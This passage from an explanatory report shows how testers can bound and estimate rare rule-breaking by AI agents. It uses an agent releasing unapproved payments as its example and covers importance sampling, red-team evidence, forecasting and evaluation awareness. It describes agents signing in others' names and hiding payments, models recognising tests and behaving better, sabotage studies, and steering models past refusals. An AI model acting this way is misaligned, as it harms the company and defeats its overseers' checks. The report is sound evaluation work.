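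A single failure in the same 520 trials has a ratio of 1.54 and would move even odds to about 61%. At this rate, then, one failure tells the company more than a clean record does. At higher rates it is the other way round. If $p$ is the higher rate and the alternative is half of it, a clean record shifts the logarithm of the odds by about $np/2$ towards safety. One failure shifts it by $\ln 2 - np/2$ towards danger. The two are equal when

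$$p \approx \frac{\ln 2}{n},$$

which for 520 trials is 1.33 in 1,000. Above that rate, the clean record is the stronger evidence. At 1 in 100, a model would produce about five failures on average, so having none is surprising, and Kaur finds that it carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure would. Even the direction can change: at rates above 2.67 in 1,000, a single failure favours the safer hypothesis, because the more dangerous one predicted more of them.

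The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts from even odds and considers an unsafe deployment a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator should then require enough trials without a violation to shift the odds by a factor of 100, which takes 9,204 trials at a violation rate of 1 in 1,000. That is about three times the number needed for the conventional 95% bound, so a company that has met that standard may still have too little evidence when one mistake is much worse than the other.

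### Why ten repeats aren't ten trials

These figures assume that the trials are independent. Repeats of one scenario usually aren't, because whatever led the agent to keep the rule the first time will probably do so again. A different scenario may give a very different result. In the purchasing test by Okamoto and colleagues, mentioning a small fine changed Gemini 3 Flash's behaviour. A tester who ran the prompt without the fine 1,000 times could get a valid bound of 0.3% for that prompt but would learn nothing about the prompt with the fine.

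Branching conversations raise the same difficulty. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. A second model ran each conversation and could roll it back to an earlier point to try another approach. The branches share their opening, so counting each as a separate trial would inflate $n$. Souly and colleagues instead report results for the last branch, for any branch and averaged over branches.

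Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If a tester runs each scenario $m$ times and the results for the same scenario have correlation $\rho$, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Suppose the payment company writes 100 scenarios and runs each ten times with no defection. If the correlation is 0.5, the design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$, and the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 182 independent trials. The upper bound is then near 1.6%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent trials. Repeating each scenario more times would barely help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed $100/0.5 = 200$ however many repeats the company runs.

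A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for some agent tasks. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) gave agents the same questions up to 64 times and measured the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in correctness that came from differences between questions. It ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that need reasoning and tools. In the company's test, those two values would give bounds of about 1.1% and 2.4%. These correlations are for correct answers, and rule violations might be more or less correlated. Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high correlation as desirable because it means the agent behaves consistently, but it also makes a rare rate harder to bound, because a consistent agent's second run on a question adds little information to the first.

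When the number of runs is fixed, it is better to add new tasks than to repeat old ones, for as long as the tester can write more. For example, with 400 runs, if differences between tasks account for five times as much variance as differences between repeats, 100 tasks run four times each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks run 40 times each.

The design effect is only an approximation for a clean record, because it comes from a formula for the variance of an average, while the chance of a clean record depends on how defection rates are distributed across scenarios. If the agent defects about 50% of the time in a few scenarios and never in the rest, the bound for the company's test is about 1.5%. A beta-binomial model, which lets the rate vary smoothly from scenario to scenario, gives a bound of about 1.0% for the same correlation of 0.5. Kaur recommends such a model over putting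 the effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials.

A record with no violations has no variation, so the tester can't estimate the correlation from it and has to assume a value or borrow one from another test. A cautious tester can instead use only the first run of each scenario. That leaves 100 independent trials and a bound of 3.0%, whatever the correlation, provided the scenarios are independent draws from the work the company cares about.

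*MobileCybench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find vulnerabilities in mobile apps, reuses 13 apps across its tasks. When its developers resampled whole apps instead of single results, the 95% interval for the main rate ran from 14.4% to 46.2%, far wider than an interval that treats every configuration as independent. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) repeats each task three times, and its four best models broke rules in 22% to 24% of runs, too close together for the benchmark to rank them. It also leaves out runs in which the model gave no usable answer. Similarly, when an agent has no recorded violations, runs that never got started shouldn't count towards $n$.

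Lee and colleagues calculate their intervals by resampling the 97 scenarios of *Unfinished-Bench*, which accounts for the clustering. But GLM 5.3 never broke a rule that the user had stated, and resampling would give that result an interval from 0% to 0%. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) has the same problem in comparisons where one group has no violations, and warns that its resampled bounds are then too optimistic. For GLM 5.3 in one condition, treating all 194 runs as independent gives an upper bound of 1.5%. But each scenario appears in two variants, so it is more cautious to count only 97 independent trials, which raises the bound to 3.0%.

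### How a prior changes the answer

Testers usually know something about an agent before the test. In Bayesian statistics, they express what they believe as a prior, a probability distribution over possible defection rates, and update it with the results. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, $\text{Beta}(a, b)$, which works as if the tester had already seen $a$ defections and $b$ clean runs. After $n$ clean trials, it becomes $\text{Beta}(a, b+n)$.

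The choice of prior usually matters little in a large sample, but it still matters when the sample contains no failures. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) compares priors that statisticians commonly call noninformative. The uniform prior, $\text{Beta}(1,1)$, gives an upper limit of about $3/(n+1)$, almost the same as the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, $\text{Beta}(0.5, 0.5)$, gives about $1.9/n$. Running more trials lowers both limits but leaves their ratio at about 1.6, because trials without failures don't increase $a$, the first parameter of the beta distribution. Each prior also puts half its probability on failure rates above 50%, which few people would believe about an agent that a company is considering deploying.

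For the payment company's 520 clean trials, the choice of prior makes a large difference:

| Prior | Mean rate after the test | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.19% | 0.57% |
| Jeffreys | 0.10% | 0.37% |
| As if from 1 defection in 1,000 earlier runs | 0.07% | 0.20% |
| As if from 3 defections in 100 earlier runs | 0.48% | 1.0% |

An informative prior can therefore give a higher or lower limit than the rule of three for the same clean record. Winkler and colleagues favour informative priors, and in medicine they have a good case. In one of their examples, a new X-ray contrast agent caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, but the old contrast agent's known rate was 0.15%, and a prior built around that figure lowers the limit to 0.11%. An AI agent has no such stable predecessor. Rates differ widely between models in current tests,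 and even a new prompt can change an agent's rate substantially. Developers also have an incentive to choose an optimistic prior. A developer that uses an informative prior should also report the bound without it, so that readers can see how much of the reassurance comes from the test.

Winkler and colleagues also warn that using a cautious upper bound can lead to a risky decision. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive for a disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. With the rule of three's upper bound as the false-positive rate, her chance of having the disorder was 1.8%. Their own estimate, based on the mean of the updated distribution, was 5.3%. A company would make the same mistake if it used the upper bound on a monitor's false-alarm rate to decide whether the monitor's first alarm was real.

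### Stopping early and trying again

The trial counts in the table hold only if the tester fixes the number in advance. The tester can still stop at the first defection and reject the agent, because it has already failed. But extending the test after a defection raises the chance of passing an agent that should fail. Suppose a tester wants to rule out a rate of 1 in 100 and plans 299 trials with no defections. If the agent defects once, the tester extends the test to 473 trials, where the bound allows one defection. If it defects again, the tester extends to 628, where the bound allows two. Each of these tests alone would pass an agent with a true rate of 1% about 5% of the time, but with three chances, the agent passes 9.3% of the time. If the tester kept extending the test without limit, the agent would eventually pass.

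Rewording the prompt and starting again after each failed test is worse. If the new wording has no effect, an agent that breaks its rules in 1% of trials has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests.

Simulated model comparisons show that checking results repeatedly increases false positives. In *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), six equally good models answered simulated questions while an evaluator checked the ranking 200 times. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly found differences between the models in 30% to 51% of runs. When the evaluator checked only once, at a time chosen in advance, this happened in less than 4% of runs. *AV-AIVAT* found a false positive rate of 61% on a simulated leaderboard when the evaluator stopped at the first favourable result.

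Testers who want to check results during testing can use a bound that stays valid whenever they stop. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, build one from an imaginary bet. In a simplified version, a gambler starts with \$1 and bets against the claim that the failure rate is at least 1%. Each clean trial multiplies the money by 1.01, and a failure wipes out nearly all of it. If the claim is true, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching \$20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore reject the claim and stop once the money reaches \$20, which takes 302 clean trials, only three more than a test with a fixed number of trials. The full method spreads the money over bets of different sizes so that one failure doesn't wipe out nearly all of it.

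Li and colleagues designed their bound for a slightly different quantity, the chance that the next run shows a type of failure that testers haven't seen before. They assume that a developer can fix known failures or plan for them. On a dataset of real coding-agent sessions, their bound was tighter than a standard estimate, even one that allowed only a single look at the data. But it leaves out repeats of known failures. If the payment company has already seen its agent pay on a single signature and the fix works only most of the time, the bound doesn't count the remaining violations, which still cost the company money.

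### Choosing scenarios after seeing the results

A tester can also invalidate a bound by removing failures after seeing them. Suppose an agent defects in 5 of 1,000 independent scenarios, which gives an upper bound of about 1.05%. The tester looks at the five, decides they were unrealistic and removes them, which reduces the bound to 0.3%. The five may have been unrealistic, but nobody checked the other 995 for the same fault.

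Testers can also change the measured rate by changing the mix of scenarios. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives an example in which the same image classifier scores 94% on a test set of mostly cats and 86% on one of mostly dogs. If testers choose the mix after seeing which kind of scenario the system handles better, the stated confidence level is no longer valid.

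This kind of selection is easy in AI experiments because running another attempt takes so little effort. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, simulated a study of anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen, in 2,430 versions that varied the model, the prompt and other settings. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could have supported almost any conclusion by choosing which version to report. Vaccaro recommends preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to the exact model version, prompts, exclusion rules and analysis before they collect data. They also disclose how many prompts they tried while designing the study. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes preregistration as virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation.

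Testers also need to fix the rule for passing in advance. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study what testers can certify from a clean record about an agent attempting a task with several stages. They warn that testers who choose the stages, the number of trials or the acceptance rule after seeing responses must recalculate the error rate of the whole procedure. To reanalyse a published record of 40 failed attempts, ten at each of four stages, they had to assume that the testers had fixed those numbers beforehand.

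Selecting test topics can also make misbehaviour more likely. Souly and colleagues based some of their research topics on earlier interactions with two of the models, choosing ones likely to provoke unusual behaviour. They confirmed no sabotage, which is more reassuring than a clean record on topics chosen because the models handled them well. But their report doesn't give the number of runs, so a reader can't calculate an upper bound. An automated grader flagged some runs, and reviewers judged all of the subset they checked to be false alarms. Whether a record is clean can thus depend on reviewers' judgements after the test, which is a reason to write the scoring rule before the test and have reviewers apply it without knowing which model produced each run.

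Testers need to explore because good scenarios usually take more than one attempt to write. They can explore with one set of scenarios and count only trials on a fresh set that neither they nor the agent's developers have used. If a counted trial reveals a violation and the company changes the prompt to prevent it, the earlier clean runs came from an agent that the company no longer plans to deploy, so the count starts again from zero.

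## Can red-teaming and targeted sampling reach rarer failures with fewer trials?

Ordinary testing takes nearly 30,000 independent clean trials to rule out a defection probability of 1 in 10,000. Other methods let testers estimate rates that low from a few hundred trials, and researchers have estimated rates as low as one in a billion on small models. Some of these methods sample the runs most likely to fail and correct the estimate for that selection. Others extrapolate from the riskiest scenarios in a test, or test a defection one step at a time. Each method relies on an assumption to make up for the missing trials, so a company has to judge that assumption as well as the estimate.

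### What a red team's result is worth

A red team's success rate applies only to its own attack, so, like a honeypot rate, it must be weighted by how often that situation occurs in deployment. Suppose the payment company hires a team that plants a forged approval in a supplier's email, and the agent releases the money in 60% of attempts. If 1 payment request in 10,000 contains a forged approval, the attack adds 0.006 percentage points to the rate of unauthorised payments, or 0.6 payments over the company's 10,000 runs. *SCARCE* (2026), a method for estimating how often language models violate safety policies, applies this weighting by calculating the rate for a stated fraction of adversarial users.

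A search for failures can also give a false impression of how common they are. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that such a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss others because it explores the wrong kind of attack.

If the red team fails to break the agent, the company needs to know how good the team is. Kaur measures this with two rates: $q_1$, how often the team's procedure succeeds against unsafe models, and $q_0$, how often it succeeds against safe ones. The discrimination of the procedure is

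$$\kappa = \left|\log_2 \frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|,$$

which is the evidence, in bits, from one failed attempt. Each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe. If the procedure succeeds against unsafe models 90% of the time and against safe ones 10% of the time, it is nine times as likely to fail against a safe model, so one failure gives $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits. A company that started with even odds should now put the probability that its agent is unsafe at 10%. To get as much evidence from a fixed set of prompts, when the choice is between a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and half that, a tester would need about 4,400 clean results.

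A red-teaming procedure that succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models gives no evidence about which kind it is testing, because it is equally likely to fail against either. If it succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 85% against safe ones, five failures in a row give 2.92 bits of evidence that the model is safe. That is less than a single failure gives when the rates are 90% and 10%. A red team that advertises only its 90% success rate against unsafe models therefore omits its rate against safe models, which a client needs to interpret a failure. Kaur's rates are illustrative and don't describe any real red team.

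If an expert sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each one based on the last reply, the whole red-teaming campaign counts as one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. Counting each prompt as a trial would make the evidence look up to a hundred times stronger than it is.

To measure $q_1$, testers need a positive control, a model they know is unsafe. The payment company could train a copy of its agent to release unapproved payments in certain situations, hand it to the red team among ordinary copies, and record how often the team exposes it. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report how often red teams succeed against them. Measuring $q_0$ is harder because it requires a model already known to be safe.

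This method needs fewer trials because it assumes that the red team does as well against the real agent as against the control. A control that defects in half of its runs is much easier to catch than an agent that defects in one of 1,000, so using that control to estimate $q_1$ for such an agent would make $q_1$ too high. The estimate would also be too high if the real agent recognised that it was being tested and behaved better. Even when the assumption holds, the result only changes the odds between two hypotheses, and the company still has no estimate of how many unauthorised payments to expect.

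### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling does give a frequency. The tester makes an altered version of the agent that defects more often, runs that version, and then corrects for the alteration. The correction is possible because a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole output. If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the runs of the altered version, the estimate is

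$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability that the real agent produces run $x$, $Q(x)$ is the probability that the altered version does, and $h(x)$ is 1 if the run contains a defection and 0 otherwise. The ratio $P/Q$ is the run's weight.

If the real agent releases a payment through an exception path once in 10,000 runs and the altered version does so once in 10, each defection has a weight of $0.0001/0.1 = 0.001$. In 500 runs of the altered version, the tester would see about 50 defections and estimate a rate of $50 \times 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001$, which matches the real agent's rate. In 500 runs of the real agent, the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no defections.

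Suppose the real agent also has another way to defect. It signs in a manager's name once in 10,000 runs, but the altered version does this only once in 100,000, so each such run has a weight of 10. A test of 500 runs has a 99.5% chance of containing none of them, and the estimate is then about 1 in 10,000, half the true rate. If one turns up, it adds $10/500$ and pushes the estimate above 2%. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many tests would be correct, but the company is likely to run the test only once.

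*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this under-coverage. It warns that testers can't rule it out by inspecting the observed weights, because the altered version rarely produces the runs with the largest weights. If the altered version never takes some route, even an unlimited number of runs won't reveal it. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) notes the same limit when testers estimate one agent's behaviour from the recorded actions of another. Testing an altered version therefore reduces the number of trials by assuming that it defects in all the ways the real agent does, in roughly the same proportions.

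In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) applied importance sampling to trained agents in simulated driving and humanoid control. They chose the situations the agent faced without changing the agent. Because a well-trained agent rarely failed, they used less robust versions of it to learn which situations were dangerous. They then tested the final agent mostly in those situations and reweighted the results.

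### Sampling from an unsafe version of a language model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied the method to language models' answers. They first showed that checking one answer per request can miss harmful ones. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT and recorded each model's most likely answer. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they drew 10,000 random answers to each, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A honeypot that each agent attempts once could miss rare defections in the same way.

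To make an unsafe version, Angell and colleagues compared the model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. The difference gives a direction associated with refusing, and partly removing it makes the model more willing to comply. Removing too much would produce answers that the original model would almost never give, which would make the importance weights vary wildly. To keep the two versions close, they blended the unsafe model's token probabilities with the original's and let the original take over after the opening tokens. They set the strength of both adjustments by searching on a tenth of the requests.

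The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000. This reduction is much smaller than in the payment example, where ordinary sampling would need more than 500,000 runs to be as precise as 500 weighted ones. Every defection in that example had the same weight, whereas real answers differ from one another and so do their weights.

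The comparison also doesn't show whether the estimates are accurate at very low rates. Angell and colleagues checked them against 10,000 ordinary samples per request and left out requests for which none of those samples were harmful. For one question, they estimate that the model Phi-4 gives a harmful answer five times in a trillion, a rate far too low for 10,000 samples to confirm.

Mistakes by the judge, the model that scores the answers, matter more as the true failure rate falls. Suppose the judge flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers by mistake. On average this adds 0.001 to the estimate, which is ten times a true rate of 1 in 10,000. More sampling would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this error. For payments, a company can avoid much of it by using code to check whether money moved without an approval.

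Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, found larger errors when they tested Angell and colleagues' method against their own. With 1,024 samples per run, averaged over five runs, Angell and colleagues' method gave estimates that were off by 31%, 44% and 129% for three kinds of harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B. Liu and colleagues' method was off by 14%, 16% and 26%. But these answers weren't very rare, occurring at rates of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. Ordinary sampling with the same budget would have had standard errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%, so the comparison gives little reason to use either method when failures are this common.

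Liu and colleagues' method, weighted ensemble, does not change the model. It starts generating many answers at once and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it groups the unfinished answers, using the model's internal activity early on and a harmfulness score later. It then copies answers in groups that have few and drops some from groups that have many. To correct for the copying, each surviving answer carries a weight, and the total weight of each group stays the same.

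The estimate is unbiased however the tester groups the answers, but a poor grouping makes it less precise. In one test, a small story-writing model produced toxic text about once in 80,000 stories. The best grouping was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, and grouping by the toxicity score alone was less than half as efficient. The method relies on some difference between unfinished runs that are heading for a defection and those that aren't. To use it on an agent, a tester would also have to copy the agent's files, tools and messages at each pause so that the branches don't interfere with one another.

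Samples from the real model also remain useful if the rules change. When Liu and colleagues broadened the definition of a toxic story after sampling, they rescored these samples and got estimates within about 15% of the reference. Samples from methods aimed at the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low under the broadest definition. If the payment company tightened its approval rule after a test, samples from an agent altered to break the old rule could miss violations of the new one.

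### Rarer events and longer runs

Yang and colleagues estimated much lower rates by training the altered version. Their method adjusts a copy of the model until the rare event becomes common, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included.

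In each event, the model had to produce a particular token somewhere in a text of at most 50 tokens. Yang and colleagues chose these simple events because they could calculate the true probability in another way. Ordinary sampling would have needed about 100 billion texts to check a rate of one in a billion to within 10%. With 128 samples from GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, the error at the 95th percentile averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. An event with a probability of one in 100 million could be estimated at one in 6 million or one in 1.6 billion. That might be precise enough to choose between two agents, but it is a wide range for a company deciding whether to pay for human review.

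The weights are harder to control for agents because their runs are long. A run's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, so small differences multiply. If the real model were 1% more likely than the altered one to choose each of 1,000 successive tokens, the weight would be about 21,000. The tools' replies cancel out if both versions use identical tools, but every token the model writes affects the weight. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't write out their reasoning first. They give a formula for longer conversations, which would need a simulated user, but didn't test it.

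The method also needs access to the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. A company that rents a model over the internet usually lacks this access and would have to rely on the developer to run the test.

Each of these estimates also applies to one fixed prompt, so a precise estimate for one invoice can be far off for the next. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more persuasive. For one question, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 7 million with the original wording to 1 in 700 with the worst rewording. In a check by ordinary sampling on 100 of the requests, 11% of the original versions produced a harmful answer within 100 samples, compared with 61% of the worst rewordings.

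### Forecasting the worst scenarios

To account for this variation between prompts, Jones and colleagues define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a small test may contain none of them. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records, provides a way to estimate those highest probabilities from the small test.

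Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Under the assumptions Jones and colleagues make, for large $n$,

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants. This is a straight line on a suitable scale, and they fit it to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. Extending the line gives the likely worst case among many more prompts.

For example, suppose the payment company measures the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 payment scenarios. One scenario in 100 has a probability above 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 1,000. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 9.2 and 6.9, so a tenfold increase in the number of scenarios reduces the negative logarithm by a quarter. Another tenfold increase brings it to 5.2. The company should expect the worst of 10,000 scenarios to have an elicitation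 probability of about 0.56%, and the worst of 100,000 about 2.1%. To forecast the chance of at least one defection, Jones and colleagues draw a probability for every future prompt from the measured values and the fitted line, then combine them.

The forecasts were tested on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the others were far off. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous for a company deciding whether to deploy. This happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the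 highest ten.

In a second experiment, which came closer to testing defection, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in different jobs and asked the model multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no tested prompt had made the misaligned answer more likely than the alternative, which is when a forecast is most useful. A model's multiple-choice answers are also easier to measure than an agent's actions over dozens of steps, and may not predict them.

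Extrapolating from the fitted line reduces the number of trials needed, but the forecast can be wrong for several reasons. The test prompts must come from the same distribution as the real ones, which is hard to ensure without sampling from real traffic. The sample must also be large enough to reach the part of the tail where the line is straight. If one invoice in 5,000 contains a misleading note that makes the agent defect half the time, a test of 1,000 invoices will probably include none of these, and results from the other invoices won't reveal the problem. The line is also fitted to only ten points, so a different sample of prompts can change the forecast considerably. Jones and colleagues extrapolated over up to three orders of magnitude. They think the method would extend further, but didn't test this because it would take millions of prompts or more.

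For agents, estimating an elicitation probability near 1 in 1,000 takes thousands of runs per scenario, or millions for 1,000 scenarios. Jones and colleagues avoided most of these runs by directly computing the probability that the model would write one specific harmful sentence. An agent can release an unapproved payment through many different sequences of actions, so its tester can't compute the probability this way. Angell and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities by importance sampling instead. They used estimates for 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst case among the remaining 70%. The predictions were reliable, but they extrapolated to a set only 2.3 times as large.

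### Estimating from the model's internals

Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) addresses a narrower problem, low-probability estimation. The model receives random inputs from a known distribution and always outputs its most likely next token. The task is to estimate how often it will output a particular rare token, with too few samples to observe that output.

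*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes flaws in Wu and Hilton's methods. Some of these methods search for inputs that trigger the token and then reweight them, as in importance sampling. For the rarest tokens, they often find no such input and estimate a rate of zero. Another method records the model's internal state just before it chooses a token. It splits each state into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder, so a thousand recorded states yield a million artificial ones. This method assumes the two parts are independent and tends to overestimate the rate when they aren't.

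Parulekar and Liu's alternative divides one rare event into a series of more common ones. It keeps the internal states that come closest to producing the token, generates new states similar to them, raises the threshold for keeping a state, and repeats. If one state in ten passes the threshold at each of six stages, the probability of passing all six is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. To generate new states, the method assumes that a smooth distribution fitted to the recorded states also describes the tail, where few or no states were recorded.

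Which method is better depends on how much underestimates matter relative to overestimates. When the two counted about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method did better than the recombination method on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A company that wants an upper bound might prefer that tendency, but it doesn't guarantee that the estimate will be above the true rate.

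As of July 2026, Parulekar and Liu were estimating rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, but only for a single output token from models with one, two or four layers. An agent has to produce many tokens and make several tool calls to make an unauthorised payment, so a company can't yet use low-probability estimation to decide whether to deploy one.

### Testing a defection one step at a time

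Some defections take several steps. To divert a payment and hide it, an agent might have to find an exception path, obtain a second person's credentials, release the money and alter the log. Testers can start the agent at each step, with the earlier ones already done, and see whether it takes it. The rate for the whole defection may be far lower than the rate for any single step.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalyse the published record of a four-step test of a dangerous capability, which includes 40 failures. At 97.5% confidence, those failures are consistent with a success rate as high as 8.8% at every step. The chance of passing all four steps in a row would then be at most $0.088^4$, or about 1 in 16,600. To reach the same bound directly, testers would need about 61,000 attempts at the whole task without a success.

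The number of attempts this allows in deployment, counting each try at a single step as one attempt, depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it has to pass all four steps in a row. The 40 clean tests then support up to 169 attempts while keeping the chance of a completed task at most 1%, and a computer-assisted proof raises this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes, with any number of failures in between, and the same tests support only 10 attempts.

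When the probability $p$ of passing each step is small, the chance of completing a task of $k$ steps within $B$ attempts is roughly

$$B\,p^k \quad\text{if failure erases everything,}\qquad \frac{(Bp)^k}{k!} \quad\text{if it erases nothing.}$$

Doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk in the first case and multiplies the risk of a four-step defection by 16 in the second.

The difference is much larger at the payment company's scale. Suppose its agents make 10,000 attempts, and it wants to keep the chance of a completed four-step defection below 1%. Under Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' formulas, it would need 116 clean step tests if every failure erased all progress, and roughly 50,000 if failures erased none. The company can influence which case applies, because an agent that keeps its notes and credentials can resume where it failed. It can wipe an agent's notes after each run,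 cancel credentials the agent has obtained, and close half-finished transactions.

These bounds assume that the agent's chance of passing a step in deployment is never higher than in the test, whatever has happened before. The tests don't check this assumption, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show how it can fail. Suppose a hidden condition, such as an ambiguous instruction, is present in 8.8% of cases and makes the agent take every step. Each step tested separately would show a rate of 8.8%, but so would the complete four-step defection, which is about 1,500 times the product of the four rates. The bounds also assume that the agent can't reach the same result another way, such as by releasing the money without the second person's credentials.

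The assumption is probably less safe for defections than for the dangerous capabilities that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues had in mind. An agent that has just reasoned its way into using an exception path still has that reasoning in its context when it reaches the next control. In the grant scenario from *Unfinished-Bench*, Gemma 4 12B first tried to sign in someone else's name and later released the payment by another route. A tester who starts an agent halfway through, with no rule-breaking in its history, may see a lower defection rate than if the agent had broken the earlier rules itself. It would be better to start from states that agents reached by breaking those rules, but a clean record doesn't contain any.

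## Will the agent behave in deployment as it did in the test?

The bounds so far describe an agent under test conditions. To apply one to deployment, a company has to assume that the agent will break its rules no more often in deployment than it did in the test. That assumption is safe if the real tasks come in the same mix as the test tasks, the tools and surrounding software work the same way, and the model behaves the same on a real task as on an identical test task.

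Any of these conditions can fail. Real suppliers may send kinds of invoice the testers never thought of. The real payment tool may time out, or show approvals on a different screen. A model may also recognise that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result.

More trials of the same kind would tighten the bound but would not fix these problems. Suppose the payment company's agent completes 30,000 test payments without a violation. The upper bound on its violation rate is then 0.01%, or one unauthorised payment over the company's 10,000 runs. But suppose 1% of real payments are refunds, which the test left out, and the agent pays 20% of those without approval. The company should then expect 20 unauthorised payments over those runs. If the agent had completed 300,000 test payments without a violation, the bound would be ten times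 lower, but the expected number of unauthorised payments would be the same.

The company can search last year's records for tasks missing from the test, and it can compare the test software with the real software. Evaluation awareness is harder to check, because the tester doesn't know which details let the agent recognize the test.

### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell the records of 413 evaluations from those of 333 real uses. Each model's score is its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Within each developer's closed models, the newest scored highest, so later models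 will probably do better.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found a starker contrast when they had GPT-5.2 classify its own runs. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of runs in each group of traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

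A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. In OpenAI's alignment tests, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) tested six open models on questions from an honesty benchmark and found no sign of awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of each model's answers.

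Mentions of being tested are becoming more common in some model families. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* reports that the rate in the open model OLMo 3.1 rose by a factor of about 1.5 during reinforcement learning. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

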